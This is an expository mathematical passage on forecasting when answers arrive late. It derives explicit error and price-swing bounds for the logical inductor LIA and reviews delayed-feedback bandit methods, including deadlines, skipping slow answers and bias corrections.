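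A program can compute every digit of pi, so the digits are not random in Martin-Löf's sense, but they may look random to an expert with limited time. The argument therefore requires a definition of randomness relative to such experts, for instance those that run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a sequence need only have those properties of random sequences that one of the experts could check. They expected EvOp to converge on such sequences, but they had no satisfactory formal definition and left the question open.

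A reviewer also asked how EvOp could distinguish different kinds of computation if it receives only a stream of outcomes. Soares answered that the intended stream also includes each program's number and the time it halted. He describes a process that runs all programs in parallel and reports each result as it occurs, for example that program 37 has just halted with output 1. The forecaster has to learn which later programs are predictable.

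The reviewers were mostly unimpressed by the result on its own, and Soares largely agreed. He saw its value in combination with a second paper by Garrabrant and others, *Inductive Coherence*. The method in that paper respects logical relations between sentences, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other add up to at most 1. EvOp was meant to solve the other half of the problem, which was learning from observed patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. MIRI announced both papers in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) and named a unified method as the remaining problem. The simplest methods for the two halves turned out to be incompatible, and Soares reports that attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction later that year.

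## Counting errors and price swings instead of days

A market can meet the definition of a logical inductor and still take any finite number of days to price a given theorem close to a dollar. But LIA, the logical inductor constructed in 2016, sets its prices so that no trader's profit can exceed an explicit limit. A trader who can recognize a certain kind of error profits from each one, so this limit also bounds how many of these errors LIA can make, whenever they occur.

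### How much one trader can win

Garrabrant and colleagues number the traders by listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, that trader does nothing that day. LIA gives every trader a series of accounts with budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. It adds up the orders from all accounts, weighting those from trader $k$'s account with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so LIA processes only finitely many traders on any day.

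Before adding an order, LIA shrinks it as much as needed to keep the account from falling below $-b$ dollars in any plausible world. The limit does not change the trades of a trader that would never have lost $b$ dollars.

LIA then searches for prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of every sentence it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. LIA uses a close approximation of these prices, which keeps the trader's total gain below $1.

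This alone does not rule out that one account wins a fortune while others lose one. But the losses are limited too. An account with budget $b$ loses at most $b$ dollars, so the weighted losses of all accounts add up to at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2.$$

Let $X$ be the gain of trader $k$ with budget $b$ in some plausible world. Its weighted gain, minus at most 2 dollars for everyone else's losses, must stay below 1 dollar. So $2^{-k-b}X-2<1$, and

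$$X<3\cdot2^{k+b}.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each of these steps to show that no trader exploits LIA, but they don't state the cap or the counts of errors and price swings that follow from it.

For trader 10 with a budget of one dollar, the cap is 6,144 dollars, but a trader's number is usually astronomically larger than 10. If the list is in order of length, a program of 800 bits comes at about position $2^{800}$, and its cap is about $2^{2^{800}}$ dollars. Much of this size comes from the choice of weights. If we replace $2^{-k}$ by $1/(k(k+1))$, which also adds up to 1 over all $k$, the proof still works and the cap becomes $3k(k+1)2^b$. That is 660 dollars for trader 10 and about $2^{1603}$ dollars for the 800-bit program.

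### Counting errors on theorems

Suppose that a program can write down one theorem for each day in polynomial time. Call a day mispriced if LIA's price for that day's theorem is below $1-e$ dollars. A trader can profit from mispriced days as follows:

1. Wait for a mispriced day and buy one share of that day's theorem.
2. Wait until the deductive process proves it, when the share is worth a dollar in every plausible world.
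3. Return to step 1.

Each round earns more than $e$ dollars. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, for which it paid less than a dollar, so a budget of $b=1$ is enough. The cap is then $6\cdot2^k$ dollars, and the trader completes at most

$$\frac{6\cdot2^k}{e}$$

rounds. For $k=10$ and $e=0.1$, this is 61,440.

This calculation is simplified. A legal trader cannot jump from buying nothing to buying a whole share when the price falls below $1-e$. It has to increase its purchase gradually, for example as the price falls from $1-e/2$ to $1-e$. Its profit per share can then be as low as $e/2$, which at most doubles the bound. LIA also ignores trader $k$ before day $k$, so the bound doesn't cover errors on the first $k-1$ days. Finally, if running the deductive process takes more than polynomial time, the trader must run it in the background and will detect some proofs late,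 which lengthens its rounds but doesn't add to their number.

We need to know the delays to convert rounds into days. Every mispriced day falls within a round, because the trader buys on any mispriced day when it is not already waiting. If the delay is always 100 days, a round lasts at most 101 days, so at most about 6.2 million days are mispriced. This gives a rate for the share of mispriced days, which is at most about 6.2 million divided by $n$ after $n$ days. That bound falls below 10% after about 62 million days, or 170,000 years.

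If the theorem from day $n$ is settled on day $2n$, each round can last as long as all the time before it. LIA could then stay within the cap and still misprice every theorem up to about day $2^{61{,}440}$, a number with about 18,500 digits. With delays this long, no forecaster can guarantee that average regret shrinks against every sequence of outcomes. The error count avoids this obstacle because every sentence on the list is true, so an adversary cannot choose the outcomes.

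The errors need not happen on consecutive days. LIA could price the listed theorems correctly for a trillion days and then make another error, as long as the trader has not yet reached its cap. A simpler example, which isn't from the papers, shows how we can know a limit on the number of events without being able to calculate when the last one happens. A machine runs all programs side by side and reports each one that halts once, with at most one report a day. On the day it reports program $j$, we write down $1/j$, and on other days we write down 0. Numbers of 0.1 or more can appear at most ten times, since only the first ten programs produce them. But no computable function can give, for every $j$, a day after which all the numbers are below $1/j$. If one did, we could run the machine until that day and check whether it had reported program $j$. If it hadn't, program $j$ would never halt,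 so the function would solve the halting problem.

An undecidable sentence on the list can stop the count. If the trader buys a share of one, no proof ever arrives and its only stake stays locked up forever. A larger budget helps if the number of undecidable sentences is limited. A trader who may hold eleven unsettled shares at once can keep trading with ten of them permanently locked up. With $k=10$ and $e=0.1$ as before, its budget of eleven dollars raises the bound to about 63 million purchases of theorems. Each further undecidable sentence requires another dollar and doubles the bound. If there are infinitely many, no fixed budget is enough.

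### Sentences that are sometimes false

For the digits of pi, the trader can't rely on every share paying out. Suppose LIA prices "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents when the right price is 10. A buyer gains 5 cents per share on average but loses on about nine purchases out of ten, and a long unlucky streak could use up its budget.

A trader can avoid ruin by staking a fixed fraction of its money. It begins with one dollar and makes its purchases on a separated subsequence, so each sentence is settled before the next purchase. For every dollar it has, it buys $\eta$ shares, where $\eta$ is at most $1/2$. If $p_i$ is the price of the $i$-th sentence and $y_i$ its truth value, the purchase multiplies the trader's money by $1+\eta(y_i-p_i)$. This factor is always positive, so the trader never loses the whole dollar. It is also at least $e^{\eta(y_i-p_i)-\eta^2}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural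 logarithms. After $r$ settled purchases, the trader's money is at most $1+6\cdot2^k$ dollars because of the cap. Taking logarithms gives

$$\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}(y_i-p_i)\;\le\;\eta+\frac{\ln(1+6\cdot2^k)}{\eta\,r}.$$

For $k=10$ and $\eta=0.03$, the prices are at most 0.32 too low on average after 1,000 settled forecasts, and at most 0.059 too low after 10,000. A trader who sells instead of buying gives a corresponding bound for prices that are too high. If we choose the best $\eta$ for each $r$, and the traders using these values are all numbered $k$ or lower, the bound is $2\sqrt{\ln(1+6\cdot2^k)/r}$. This bound has the form $C/\sqrt r$, like the one for defensive forecasting. But $r$ counts only forecasts in the separated subsequence, so exponential delays make the bound as useless in practice as EvOp's.

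### Price swings need no proofs

A trader can make money on an undecidable sentence if its price keeps moving. Suppose the trader buys a share whenever the price falls to 40 cents and sells it when the price rises to 50 cents. After the sale it no longer owns the share, so its ten-cent profit is the same in every plausible world. This profit does not depend on whether the sentence is true or whether the deductive process ever settles it.

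Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price moved from below $p-\varepsilon$ to above $p+\varepsilon$ and back infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited profits. The trader has to limit its holdings, however. If it bought ten shares in the first dip, a hundred in the second and a thousand in the third, it would profit from each completed swing but risk more and more on the next, so it would not exploit the market. Their trader therefore never owns more than one share. It also trades gradually, which reduces its guaranteed profit per completed swing from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

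Combined with the profit cap, this proof of convergence also bounds the number of swings. A trader with a budget of one dollar who earns $e$ dollars per swing can complete at most $6\cdot2^k/e$ swings, the same bound as for errors on theorems. For $k=10$, the price of a sentence can rise from 40 cents or less to 50 cents or more at most 61,440 times, or twice that if we allow for gradual trading. The bound holds even for "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which the deductive process never settles. The number $k$ depends on the trader, who watches one particular sentence and pair of prices. Given these, a program can write out the trader and look up its position on LIA's list, so the bound is computable.

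Probability theory has a similar result for martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. One example is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives to a fixed claim as evidence comes in. Doob's upcrossing inequality implies that such a probability rises from 40% or less to 50% or more at most four times on average. The proof also uses a gambler who buys low and sells high. The bound for LIA is far larger, but it holds with certainty and doesn't require the truth values to be random.

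*On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (Neri and Powell, 2024) describes a method for bounding the number of all swings of a given size, not just those between two fixed prices. A swing of size $\varepsilon$ occurs when the prices on two days differ by at least $\varepsilon$, and we count only swings that do not overlap in time. The method divides the range of prices into $m=\lceil2/\varepsilon\rceil$ equal intervals. Each interval is at most half as wide as a swing, so every swing crosses at least one interval completely. A limit on the crossings of each interval therefore limits the total number of swings.

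A single trader can watch all the intervals by trading up to $1/m$ of a share in each. When the price rises across an interval, the trader earns $1/m$ of the interval's width, or $1/m^2$ dollars. The cap allows at most $6\cdot2^k m^2$ such rises in total, and in each interval the number of falls exceeds the number of rises by at most one. The number of swings is therefore at most

$$12\cdot2^k m^2+m.$$

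For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, there are 20 intervals and at most 4,915,220 swings of ten cents or more, again before allowing for gradual trading.

### Calm stretches

A limit on the number of price swings doesn't determine when the last one happens, but it does limit how long a forecaster has to wait for a calm stretch. A price is calm on a stretch of days if all its values on those days are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The required length $g(n)$ may depend on the day $n$ when the stretch begins. For any choice of $g$, a convergent price has some calm stretch from day $n$ to day $n+g(n)$. Tao discussed this property, called metastability, in a 2007 essay on finite versions of statements about infinity.

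Although metastability requires calm only over finite stretches, a sequence that has it for every $\varepsilon$ and every $g$ must converge. If a price kept moving by $\varepsilon$ forever, we could choose $g(n)$ long enough to include the next movement after day $n$, and no stretch of that length would be calm. The advantage of metastability is that we can confirm that a price is calm from day $n$ to day $n+g(n)$ by looking at finitely many prices, whereas no finite check can confirm that it will be calm forever.

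Ergodic averages are running averages of a measurement on a system that repeatedly undergoes the same transformation. They converge, but *Local stability of ergodic averages* (Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner, 2007) constructs a computable transformation and a computable measurement for which no computable function bounds the rate of convergence. The paper still gives an explicit bound on the start of a calm stretch. This bound depends only on $\varepsilon$, the size of the measurement and the required length of the stretch, not on the transformation.

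The rate itself is computable if the transformation is ergodic, meaning that it never keeps a part of the system separate from the rest. The running averages then converge to the average over the whole system, which is computable, and Avigad and colleagues show how to get a rate from it. But knowing the limit isn't always enough to compute a rate. They note that some computable sequences converge to 0 without a computable rate, as the sequence of halted programs does. Similarly, we know that LIA's price for each theorem converges to a dollar, but we have no general way to compute when it will stay close.

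### How long to wait for a calm stretch

Neri and Powell show how to get from a count of swings to a bound on the wait. Let $J$ be the largest possible number of swings and write $\tilde g(n)=n+g(n)$ for the end of a stretch that begins on day $n$. Start at day 0 and place stretches end to end, so that the first runs from day 0 to $\tilde g(0)$, the second from $\tilde g(0)$ to $\tilde g(\tilde g(0))$, and so on. If none of the first $J+1$ stretches were calm, each would contain a swing, and there would be $J+1$ swings in all. So at least one of them is calm, and it begins no later than day

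$$\tilde g^{(J)}(0),$$

where the exponent means applying $\tilde g$ a total of $J$ times.

For LIA we start at day $k$ instead of day 0, because the swing count does not cover earlier days. The table shows the result for $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, where $J$ is about 4.9 million.

| Required length of a calm stretch starting on day $n$ | Latest day on which the first such stretch begins |
|---|---|
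| 1,000 days | about 4.9 billion |
| $n$ days | about $10\cdot2^{4.9\text{ million}}$ |
| $2^n$ days | more than a tower of 4.9 million 2s |

The first bound is about 13 million years and the second has nearly 1.5 million digits. As with EvOp, the explicit bound comes from iterating a function, but here we choose the function ourselves. The bound does not involve proof delays, so it applies to undecidable sentences. We could also ask for a long stretch without any mispriced theorems, but the bound for that does involve the delays, because after each error the trader has to wait for a proof before it can profit from another.

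The size of the bound depends heavily on $J$. For a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never decreases, $J$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$, which is ten for $\varepsilon=0.1$. But Specker showed that some computable sequences of this kind have no computable rate of convergence. For martingales whose average absolute value stays below $K$, Neri and Powell prove that, with probability above $1-\lambda$, a calm stretch occurs within a number of iterations proportional to $(K/\lambda\varepsilon)^2$. The bound for LIA also grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, but with a factor of $2^k$ in place of the dependence on $K$ and $\lambda$.

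A count of swings is more informative than a bound on calm stretches. Neri and Powell report that some sequences have a computable bound on when a calm stretch occurs but none on the number of swings, while others have a computable bound on the number of swings but no computable rate. *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (2019) describes a notion between the bound on calm stretches and the bound on swings, which Kohlenbach and Safarik call effective learnability. In its simplest form, a procedure guesses a day after which the sequence is calm and replaces the guess whenever a later movement proves it wrong, and the number of guesses has a known limit.

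A forecaster who uses LIA can apply this procedure to a price. Each time the price swings by ten cents, the forecaster guesses that this was the last swing. They will revise the guess at most 4,915,220 times, and the final guess will be right. But they won't know that a guess is final unless they have counted all the swings that the bound allows, and most prices will probably stabilize long before that.

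A theorem's price can be wrong without swinging. It might stay at 50 cents for a million days before the theorem is proved. A trader who buys a share on the first day can't sell it for more during that time, and the share isn't worth a dollar until the proof arrives. The swing count therefore doesn't limit how long the price stays at 50 cents, and the error count limits it only if we know how long the proof will take.

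## Deadlines, and ignoring the slowest answers

LIA can keep a theorem's probability at 1/2 until the proof arrives, however long that takes. A forecaster who wants a convergence rate in days can either change the question so that its answer always comes on a known day, or keep the question and ignore any answer that takes too long.

### Questions with a deadline

A deadline question replaces "$\phi_n$ is true" with "the deductive process will have proved $\phi_n$ by day $f(n)$", where $f$ is a function the forecaster can compute. On day $f(n)$ the forecaster can answer the question by checking whether $\phi_n$ is in $D_{f(n)}$, even if $\phi_n$ is undecidable.

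In the standard deductive process, this means asking whether $\phi_n$ has a proof of at most $f(n)$ characters, the kind of question Gödel raised in his letter to von Neumann. The forecaster must take the answer from the database rather than wait for Peano arithmetic to prove that $\phi_n$ has no such proof. The obvious way to prove this is to check every string of up to $f(n)$ characters, so the resulting proof is exponentially longer than $f(n)$ and would appear long after the deadline.

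With $f(n)=n+d$, every answer is available after $d$ days, and the error per forecast is at most $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$, as for any constant delay. For a deadline of 99 days, the bound falls to 0.01 after a million forecasts. Deadlines such as $n+\sqrt n$ also give a rate, though a slower one.

With $f(n)=2n$, about half of the answers are always missing, and the bound for all forecasts together stays near 0.71. The bound still shrinks on a separated subsequence. If the forecaster has $D_n$ before making the forecast of day $n$, as LIA does, the forecasts of days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on form such a subsequence. By day 1,000,000 it has 20 members, so their error is at most $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. Lowering this bound to 0.01 requires 10,000 members, and the last of them falls on day $2^{9{,}999}$, a number with about 3,000 digits. A tighter deadline of $1.01n$ gives roughly 1,000 members by day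 1,000,000 and a bound of about 0.03.

Lin and colleagues also study a learner that observes only the loss of the subset it chose. If delays grow more slowly than $t^\gamma$, its average regret after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-(1-\gamma)/3}$. This shrinks more slowly than with full information, but it too stops shrinking at $\gamma=1$.

### Unproved does not mean false

A good forecast of whether a sentence will be proved by a deadline can be a very bad forecast of whether the sentence is true. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent. The deductive process never proves the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so a forecaster who always announces 0 is right for every deadline, even though the sentence is true.

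A theorem whose proof is long enough at first gets the same answers as an undecidable sentence. The sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic of at most $10^{100}$ characters" is provable, but no proof appears until after day $10^{100}$. With a deadline of $2n$, the answer is no until at least day $5\cdot10^{99}$.

Every forecast can even fail in this way. Let $\phi_n$ be "This sentence has no proof of at most $f(n)$ characters". All these sentences are theorems, but none has a proof short enough to meet its deadline. A forecaster who announces 0 each day therefore has no error on the deadline questions but the largest possible error on the truth of the sentences.

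To turn a rate for deadlines into a bound on truth, we need to know how many true sentences miss their deadlines. Let $u$ be the share of all sentences that are true but still unproved at the deadline. If the theory proves no false sentences, the average forecast differs from the share of true sentences by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}}+u.$$

This bound, which is not from a paper, follows by adding the two possible gaps. Only the first term shrinks as the forecaster makes more forecasts. A later deadline usually lowers $u$ but raises the first term. Suppose 5% of the sentences are true but unproved after 99 days, and 2% after 399 days. The shorter deadline gives the better bound after 10,000 forecasts (0.15 compared with 0.22), but the longer one gives the better bound after a million (0.04 compared with 0.06). A forecaster does not normally know $u$, because the unproved sentences include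 both theorems with long proofs and false sentences.

Forecasting proofs and refutations separately helps somewhat. If the forecaster gives probability $p$ that the deductive process will prove a sentence by the deadline and probability $r$ that it will refute the sentence by then, the probability that the sentence is true should lie between $p$ and $1-r$. In the example of 100 programs, 60 halt, 25 provably never halt, and 15 never halt but can't be proved not to. A late enough deadline gives $p=0.6$ and $r=0.25$, so the share of programs that halt is between 60% and 75%. For the consistency of Peano arithmetic, both probabilities are close to 0, so the range is nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1.

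A deadline forecast also depends on the prover. The probability that a sentence will have a proof next year goes up if someone buys a faster computer or the database accepts proofs from a stronger theory, although the sentence is no more likely to be true. A forecaster therefore has to learn both which sentences are true and how quickly this particular process proves them.

### Giving up on slow answers

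The second approach keeps the original question but limits the wait. Most of the research concerns multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of $K$ actions and sees only the loss of the action it chose. Forecasting is easier in this respect because it is a game with full information.

Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, wrap a bandit algorithm in a procedure called Skipper, which discards every answer that takes $\beta$ rounds or longer. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so each skipped round adds at most 1 to the regret. The wrapped algorithm then only has to deal with delays below $\beta$. If the learner knows each delay when it chooses its action, the procedure can adjust $\beta$ as it goes along and achieve a regret of order

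$$\min_\beta\Bigl(|S_\beta|+\beta\ln K+\frac{KT+D_\beta}{\beta}\Bigr),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $|S_\beta|$ the number of skipped rounds, and $D_\beta$ the total delay of the others.

Skipping helps most when a few answers account for nearly all of the delay. In an example by Thune and colleagues, the answers to the first $\sqrt{KT/\ln K}$ rounds arrive only at the end, and all others arrive immediately. This report worked out the case of $K = 10$ actions and $T = 10^6$ rounds, in which about 2,100 answers are late. Without constants, the regret bound based on the total delay is about 69,000, and the bound with skipping is about 12,000.

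A forecaster rarely knows how long a proof will take, whereas a laboratory may know from its backlog how long a test will take. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) describes a learner that doesn't need to know the delays in advance. It starts waiting for every answer, keeps a running total of the time spent waiting, and gives up on a round once its wait exceeds a threshold based on that total. *A Best-of-both-worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2023) shows that, in a similar scheme, the learner never gives up on more than one round at a time, because the threshold never falls and older rounds reach it first.

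Skipping also works for the calibration bound, although this application is not in the papers. Suppose the forecaster runs one copy of defensive forecasting and ignores every answer that takes $\beta$ days or longer. If $u$ now denotes the share of forecasts skipped in this way, the error per forecast is at most

$$u+\sqrt{\frac{1+2\beta}{n}}.$$

The skipped forecasts add at most $u$ to the error, and the earlier bound for missing answers applies to the rest. If 5% of the sentences are undecidable and the deductive process settles all others within 100 days, the error after a million forecasts is at most about 0.064. The bound for BOLD is 0.22, because 50,000 of its copies still have no answer.

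As $n$ grows, this bound levels off at $u$. No other method can remove the problem entirely, because the hidden 5% could all be true or all be false, and the forecaster can't tell which. The overall share of true sentences differs by 0.05 between the two cases, so the average forecast must be off by at least 0.025 in one of them. Skipping also doesn't help with the digits of pi at position $10^n$, because the forecaster would skip almost all of them.

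### When answers and delays are random

The penalty for missing answers can be much smaller if the settled cases are a fair sample of all cases. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, assume that rewards and delays come from a fixed probability distribution, independently in each round. Delays may be infinite. Write $d(q)$ for the $q$-quantile of the delay, the shortest wait within which an answer arrives with probability at least $q$. If the delay does not depend on the reward, the regret is of order

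$$\min_q\Bigl(\frac{R^0_T}{q}+d(q)\Bigr),$$

where $R^0_T$ is the regret without delay. Suppose that half of the answers arrive immediately and the other half never do. With $q=1/2$, the missing answers only double the bound, whereas bounds based on the number of missing answers grow in proportion to $T$.

Suppose the learner knew in advance which answers would be fast. It could run an ordinary algorithm on those rounds and repeat the algorithm's latest choice on the others. It would then do about as well on the slow rounds as on the fast ones, because the speed of an answer is unrelated to the reward. The actual algorithm achieves a similar result without this knowledge. It tries all remaining actions in turn and drops an action once the answers show that it is inferior.

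This argument fails if good results take longer to arrive than bad ones. For that case, Lancewicki and colleagues calculate two averages for each action, an optimistic one that counts every missing reward as 1 and a pessimistic one that counts it as 0. The true average lies between them, apart from sampling error. The algorithm drops an action only when its optimistic estimate is below another action's pessimistic estimate. If $\Delta$ is the difference in average reward between the two best actions, the delay adds regret of order $\log K\cdot d(1-\Delta/4)$.

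If two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a difference of 0.1, the bound depends on how long it takes for 97.5% of the answers to arrive. If more than 2.5% never arrive, the bound gives no guarantee. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because Lancewicki and colleagues construct cases with two actions in which every learner has a regret of at least $\frac12\Delta\,d(1-2\Delta)$.

They also ran a simulation with three actions and 60,000 rounds, in which the successes of the best action and the failures of the others arrived 5,000 rounds late. The standard elimination method dropped the best action and never recovered. Another common method, which uses only the rewards received so far, favored the worse actions at first and had more regret by the end than the two-average method.

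### How many answers may be missing

The critical point comes when the share of an inferior action's answers that never arrive equals $\Delta$, the amount by which that action is worse than the best one. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) describes an algorithm that can learn if, for some fixed $c<1$, this share is at most $c\Delta$ for every inferior action, even if all of the best action's answers are missing.

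At $c=1$, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that shrinks to zero. For an example along the lines of Han's proof, suppose the learner sees 90% of each of two actions' results, and half of the results it sees for each action are successes. In one world, the missing results of the first action are all successes and those of the second are all failures. In the other world, it is the reverse. The better action succeeds 55% of the time and the worse one 45%, so the difference is 0.1, exactly the share of missing results. The learner sees the same results in both worlds, so in at least one of them it loses an average of at least 0.05 per round, however long it plays.

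Learning becomes slow well before this point. The part of Han's bound that does not depend on the delay contains the factor $1/(1-c)^2$, which is 100 for $c=0.9$. Han proves that this factor is unavoidable in general.

Missing results are less of a problem if only one kind can go missing. Han's algorithm counts missing rewards as 1, so a success that never arrives does no harm. Similarly, the earlier remedy for halting programs counts every unsettled program as one that never halts. In both cases the learner must know which result might stay hidden. The bound gives a date only if the other result arrives within a known time, and halting programs have no known time limit.

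Han tests the idea on a learner that has to find the most accurate of four programs for recognizing handwritten digits, using 1,797 images. In one version, a verifier reports every error but confirms only 5% of the best program's correct answers. The best program's accuracy among the reported cases is about 66%, which is lower than that of the two worst programs. (Its real accuracy, calculated from Han's formula, is about 97.5%.) In another version, the two best programs both have this problem. After 65,536 rounds, Han's algorithm had 19% of the regret of choosing at random. A learner that relied on the reported cases had about 31% in the first version and between 133% and 168% in the second, which is worse than choosing at random.

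This protection increases regret when the reports are not misleading. In four versions where the reported averages approach the true ones, the simpler learner had between 6% and 15% of the regret of random choice after 16,384 rounds, compared with about 40% for Han's algorithm.

Dependence between answers and delays also costs more when the learner generalizes across actions. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, describe each action by $k$ numerical features and let the expected loss be a weighted sum of them. A forecaster might describe sentences by features such as length or logical form in the same way. If delays do not depend on losses, the regret is of order

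$$\min_q\Bigl(\sqrt{\frac{kT\log(KT)}{q}}+\max_a Q(q;a)\Bigr),$$

where $Q(q;a)$ is the $q$-quantile of the delay for action $a$. Taking $q=1/2$ turns the delay term into the longest average delay of any action. If delays do depend on losses, that term grows by a factor of $\sqrt k$, and Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the delay costs about ten times as much.

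### When "no" looks like "not yet"

In online advertising, a purchase confirms that an advertisement worked, but no event confirms that an advertisement failed. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite data from the company Criteo in which 35% of purchases came within the first hour and about 13% came more than two weeks after the advertisement. They study a learner that can no longer observe a purchase after $m$ rounds. A theorem prover that never searches for refutations and stops after $m$ days would give a forecaster the same kind of data.

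A learner given the distribution of purchase delays can correct for the missing purchases. Let $\tau_s$ be the probability that a purchase, if there is one, happens within $s$ rounds of the advertisement. The learner divides the number of purchases so far by a weighted count of advertisements, where an advertisement shown $s$ rounds ago counts as $\tau_s$, or as $\tau_m$ if $s > m$.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a prover finds half of the proofs that exist within 10 days and 80% within 30 days, when it stops. It started on 40 sentences at least 30 days ago and on another 60 sentences 10 days ago. If it has found 31 proofs so far, the raw share is 31%. But the reduced number of sentences is $40\times0.8+60\times0.5=62$, so the corrected estimate of the share with proofs is $31/62$, or 50%.

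Stopping the search early also makes it harder to compare actions. For two actions with success rates of 60% and 50%, a formula by Vernade and colleagues implies that the regret of any consistently good algorithm must eventually grow at least as fast as $4.9\ln T$ without a cutoff. If the cutoff hides half of all successes, this lower bound rises to $8.1\ln T$, even though hidden successes do not count toward the regret.

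The correction requires a known delay distribution that has a finite mean and does not depend on the action. Advertisers can estimate such a distribution from past sales. A forecaster could measure how long earlier proofs took, but would have to assume that future proofs will take about as long.

### Do proofs meet these conditions?

The results on skipping apply quite well to proofs. Thune and colleagues let an adversary fix all losses and delays before the first round, in any combination. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the delays in advance, and its losses may be random or adversarial. Truth values and proof lengths are likewise fixed in advance, except for sentences about the forecaster's own announcements. The bound holds even if false sentences take longer to settle, because it already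 allows for the worst outcome on every skipped forecast.

Van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi (2021) write in *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays* that it is not clear how to apply skipping when the learner's choice affects the delay. A forecaster avoids this problem as long as someone else chooses the sentences, because announcing a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.8 does not change when the proof arrives.

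The quantile bounds are harder to justify because they require a probability distribution, and no known distribution governs the delays of mathematical proofs in general. The bounds without a correction for bias also require the delay to be independent of the answer, which fails for halting programs. *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (Wu and Wager, 2022) analyzes a different bandit algorithm and allows infinite delays, but it also mainly assumes independence.

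A forecaster can create a distribution by drawing sentences at random from a fixed pool and starting a separate prover on each one the day it is drawn. Truth and delay are then random in the required sense, although each sentence has a fixed truth value and a fixed proof length. The provers need to be separate because a single deductive process running through the whole pool would shorten the delays over time, so the distribution would change from day to day.

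The quantile $d(q)$ then exists, and the algorithms of Lancewicki and colleagues don't require its value. But we must have a number for $d(q)$ to calculate how many days the forecaster needs. We can prove one for some classes of sentences. For instance, if the pool contains only questions about programs with a known limit on their running time, that limit also bounds the delay. For a pool of all sentences of a given length, no computable function bounds the delay of the slowest theorem, so a claim about the highest quantiles would usually be an assumption.

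An assumption that restores a rate would have to specify the pool of sentences, the method of drawing from it, the prover, and the prover's axioms. It would also have to state what share of the sentences the prover settles within a given number of days, such as 97.5% within 1,000 days. Past results can count against the claimed share, for example if many more than 2.5% of the sentences are still open after 1,000 days.

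The assumption would also have to say how settling depends on truth. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of true and false sentences that the prover has settled, and let $s$ be the share of true sentences among the settled ones. If $q$ is now the share of true sentences in the whole pool, the formula from the halting example becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac ba.$$

For the 100 programs, 60 of the 85 settled ones halt, so $s/(1-s)$ is 2.4. If we assume that the prover settles non-halting programs at least half as often as halting ones, but no more often, we can conclude that between 55% and 71% of all programs halt; the correct share is 60%. Without this assumption, the share could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, depending on the 15 open cases. Since we cannot calculate $b/a$ from the settled programs, the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the prover works.

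### Testing while answers are pending

Scoring only the answered questions before a deadline can make a forecaster look too pessimistic, because a "yes" can come early but a "no" comes only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 sentences a 30% chance of being proved by day 99, and the deductive process has proved 200 of them by day 50. Every answer so far is yes, so the 30% forecasts look far too low if we score only those 200. To test the forecaster fairly, we should wait until day 99 before scoring any of the sentences.

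We could instead ask how many of the sentences have a proof by today. Lindon and Kallus (2026) take this approach in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, for experiments in which results arrive late or never. They count each outcome as zero until it arrives, which is correct because they estimate the total reward to date, not the total that will eventually come in.

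Their method produces a confidence sequence, which gives a range of plausible values for each day. All the ranges are correct at once with a stated probability, though this guarantee is approximate and improves as the experiment grows. An ordinary 95% range is reliable only on a day chosen in advance. Someone who looks every day and stops at a striking result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

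To compare two provers in this way, we could toss a coin to decide which one gets each new sentence. If prover A has found 210 proofs and prover B 180, we estimate that with all the sentences A would have found 420 by now and B 360. The method then gives a range around the difference of 60. This needs no assumptions about proof delays or their relation to truth, because the only randomness comes from the coin. But the result applies only up to today. Lindon and Kallus point out that the better option may change with the length of the wait. In this example, A may just be finding the same proofs sooner than B.

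The delays do make it harder to compare two provers. For a single prover, we can analyze the estimate as a series of fair bets by imagining that we learn the result of each coin toss when that prover would have found the proof. But the two provers would find it at different times, and Lindon and Kallus prove that no order of revealing the tosses makes the difference between the provers a series of fair bets. They therefore calculate a separate range for each prover and combine the two.

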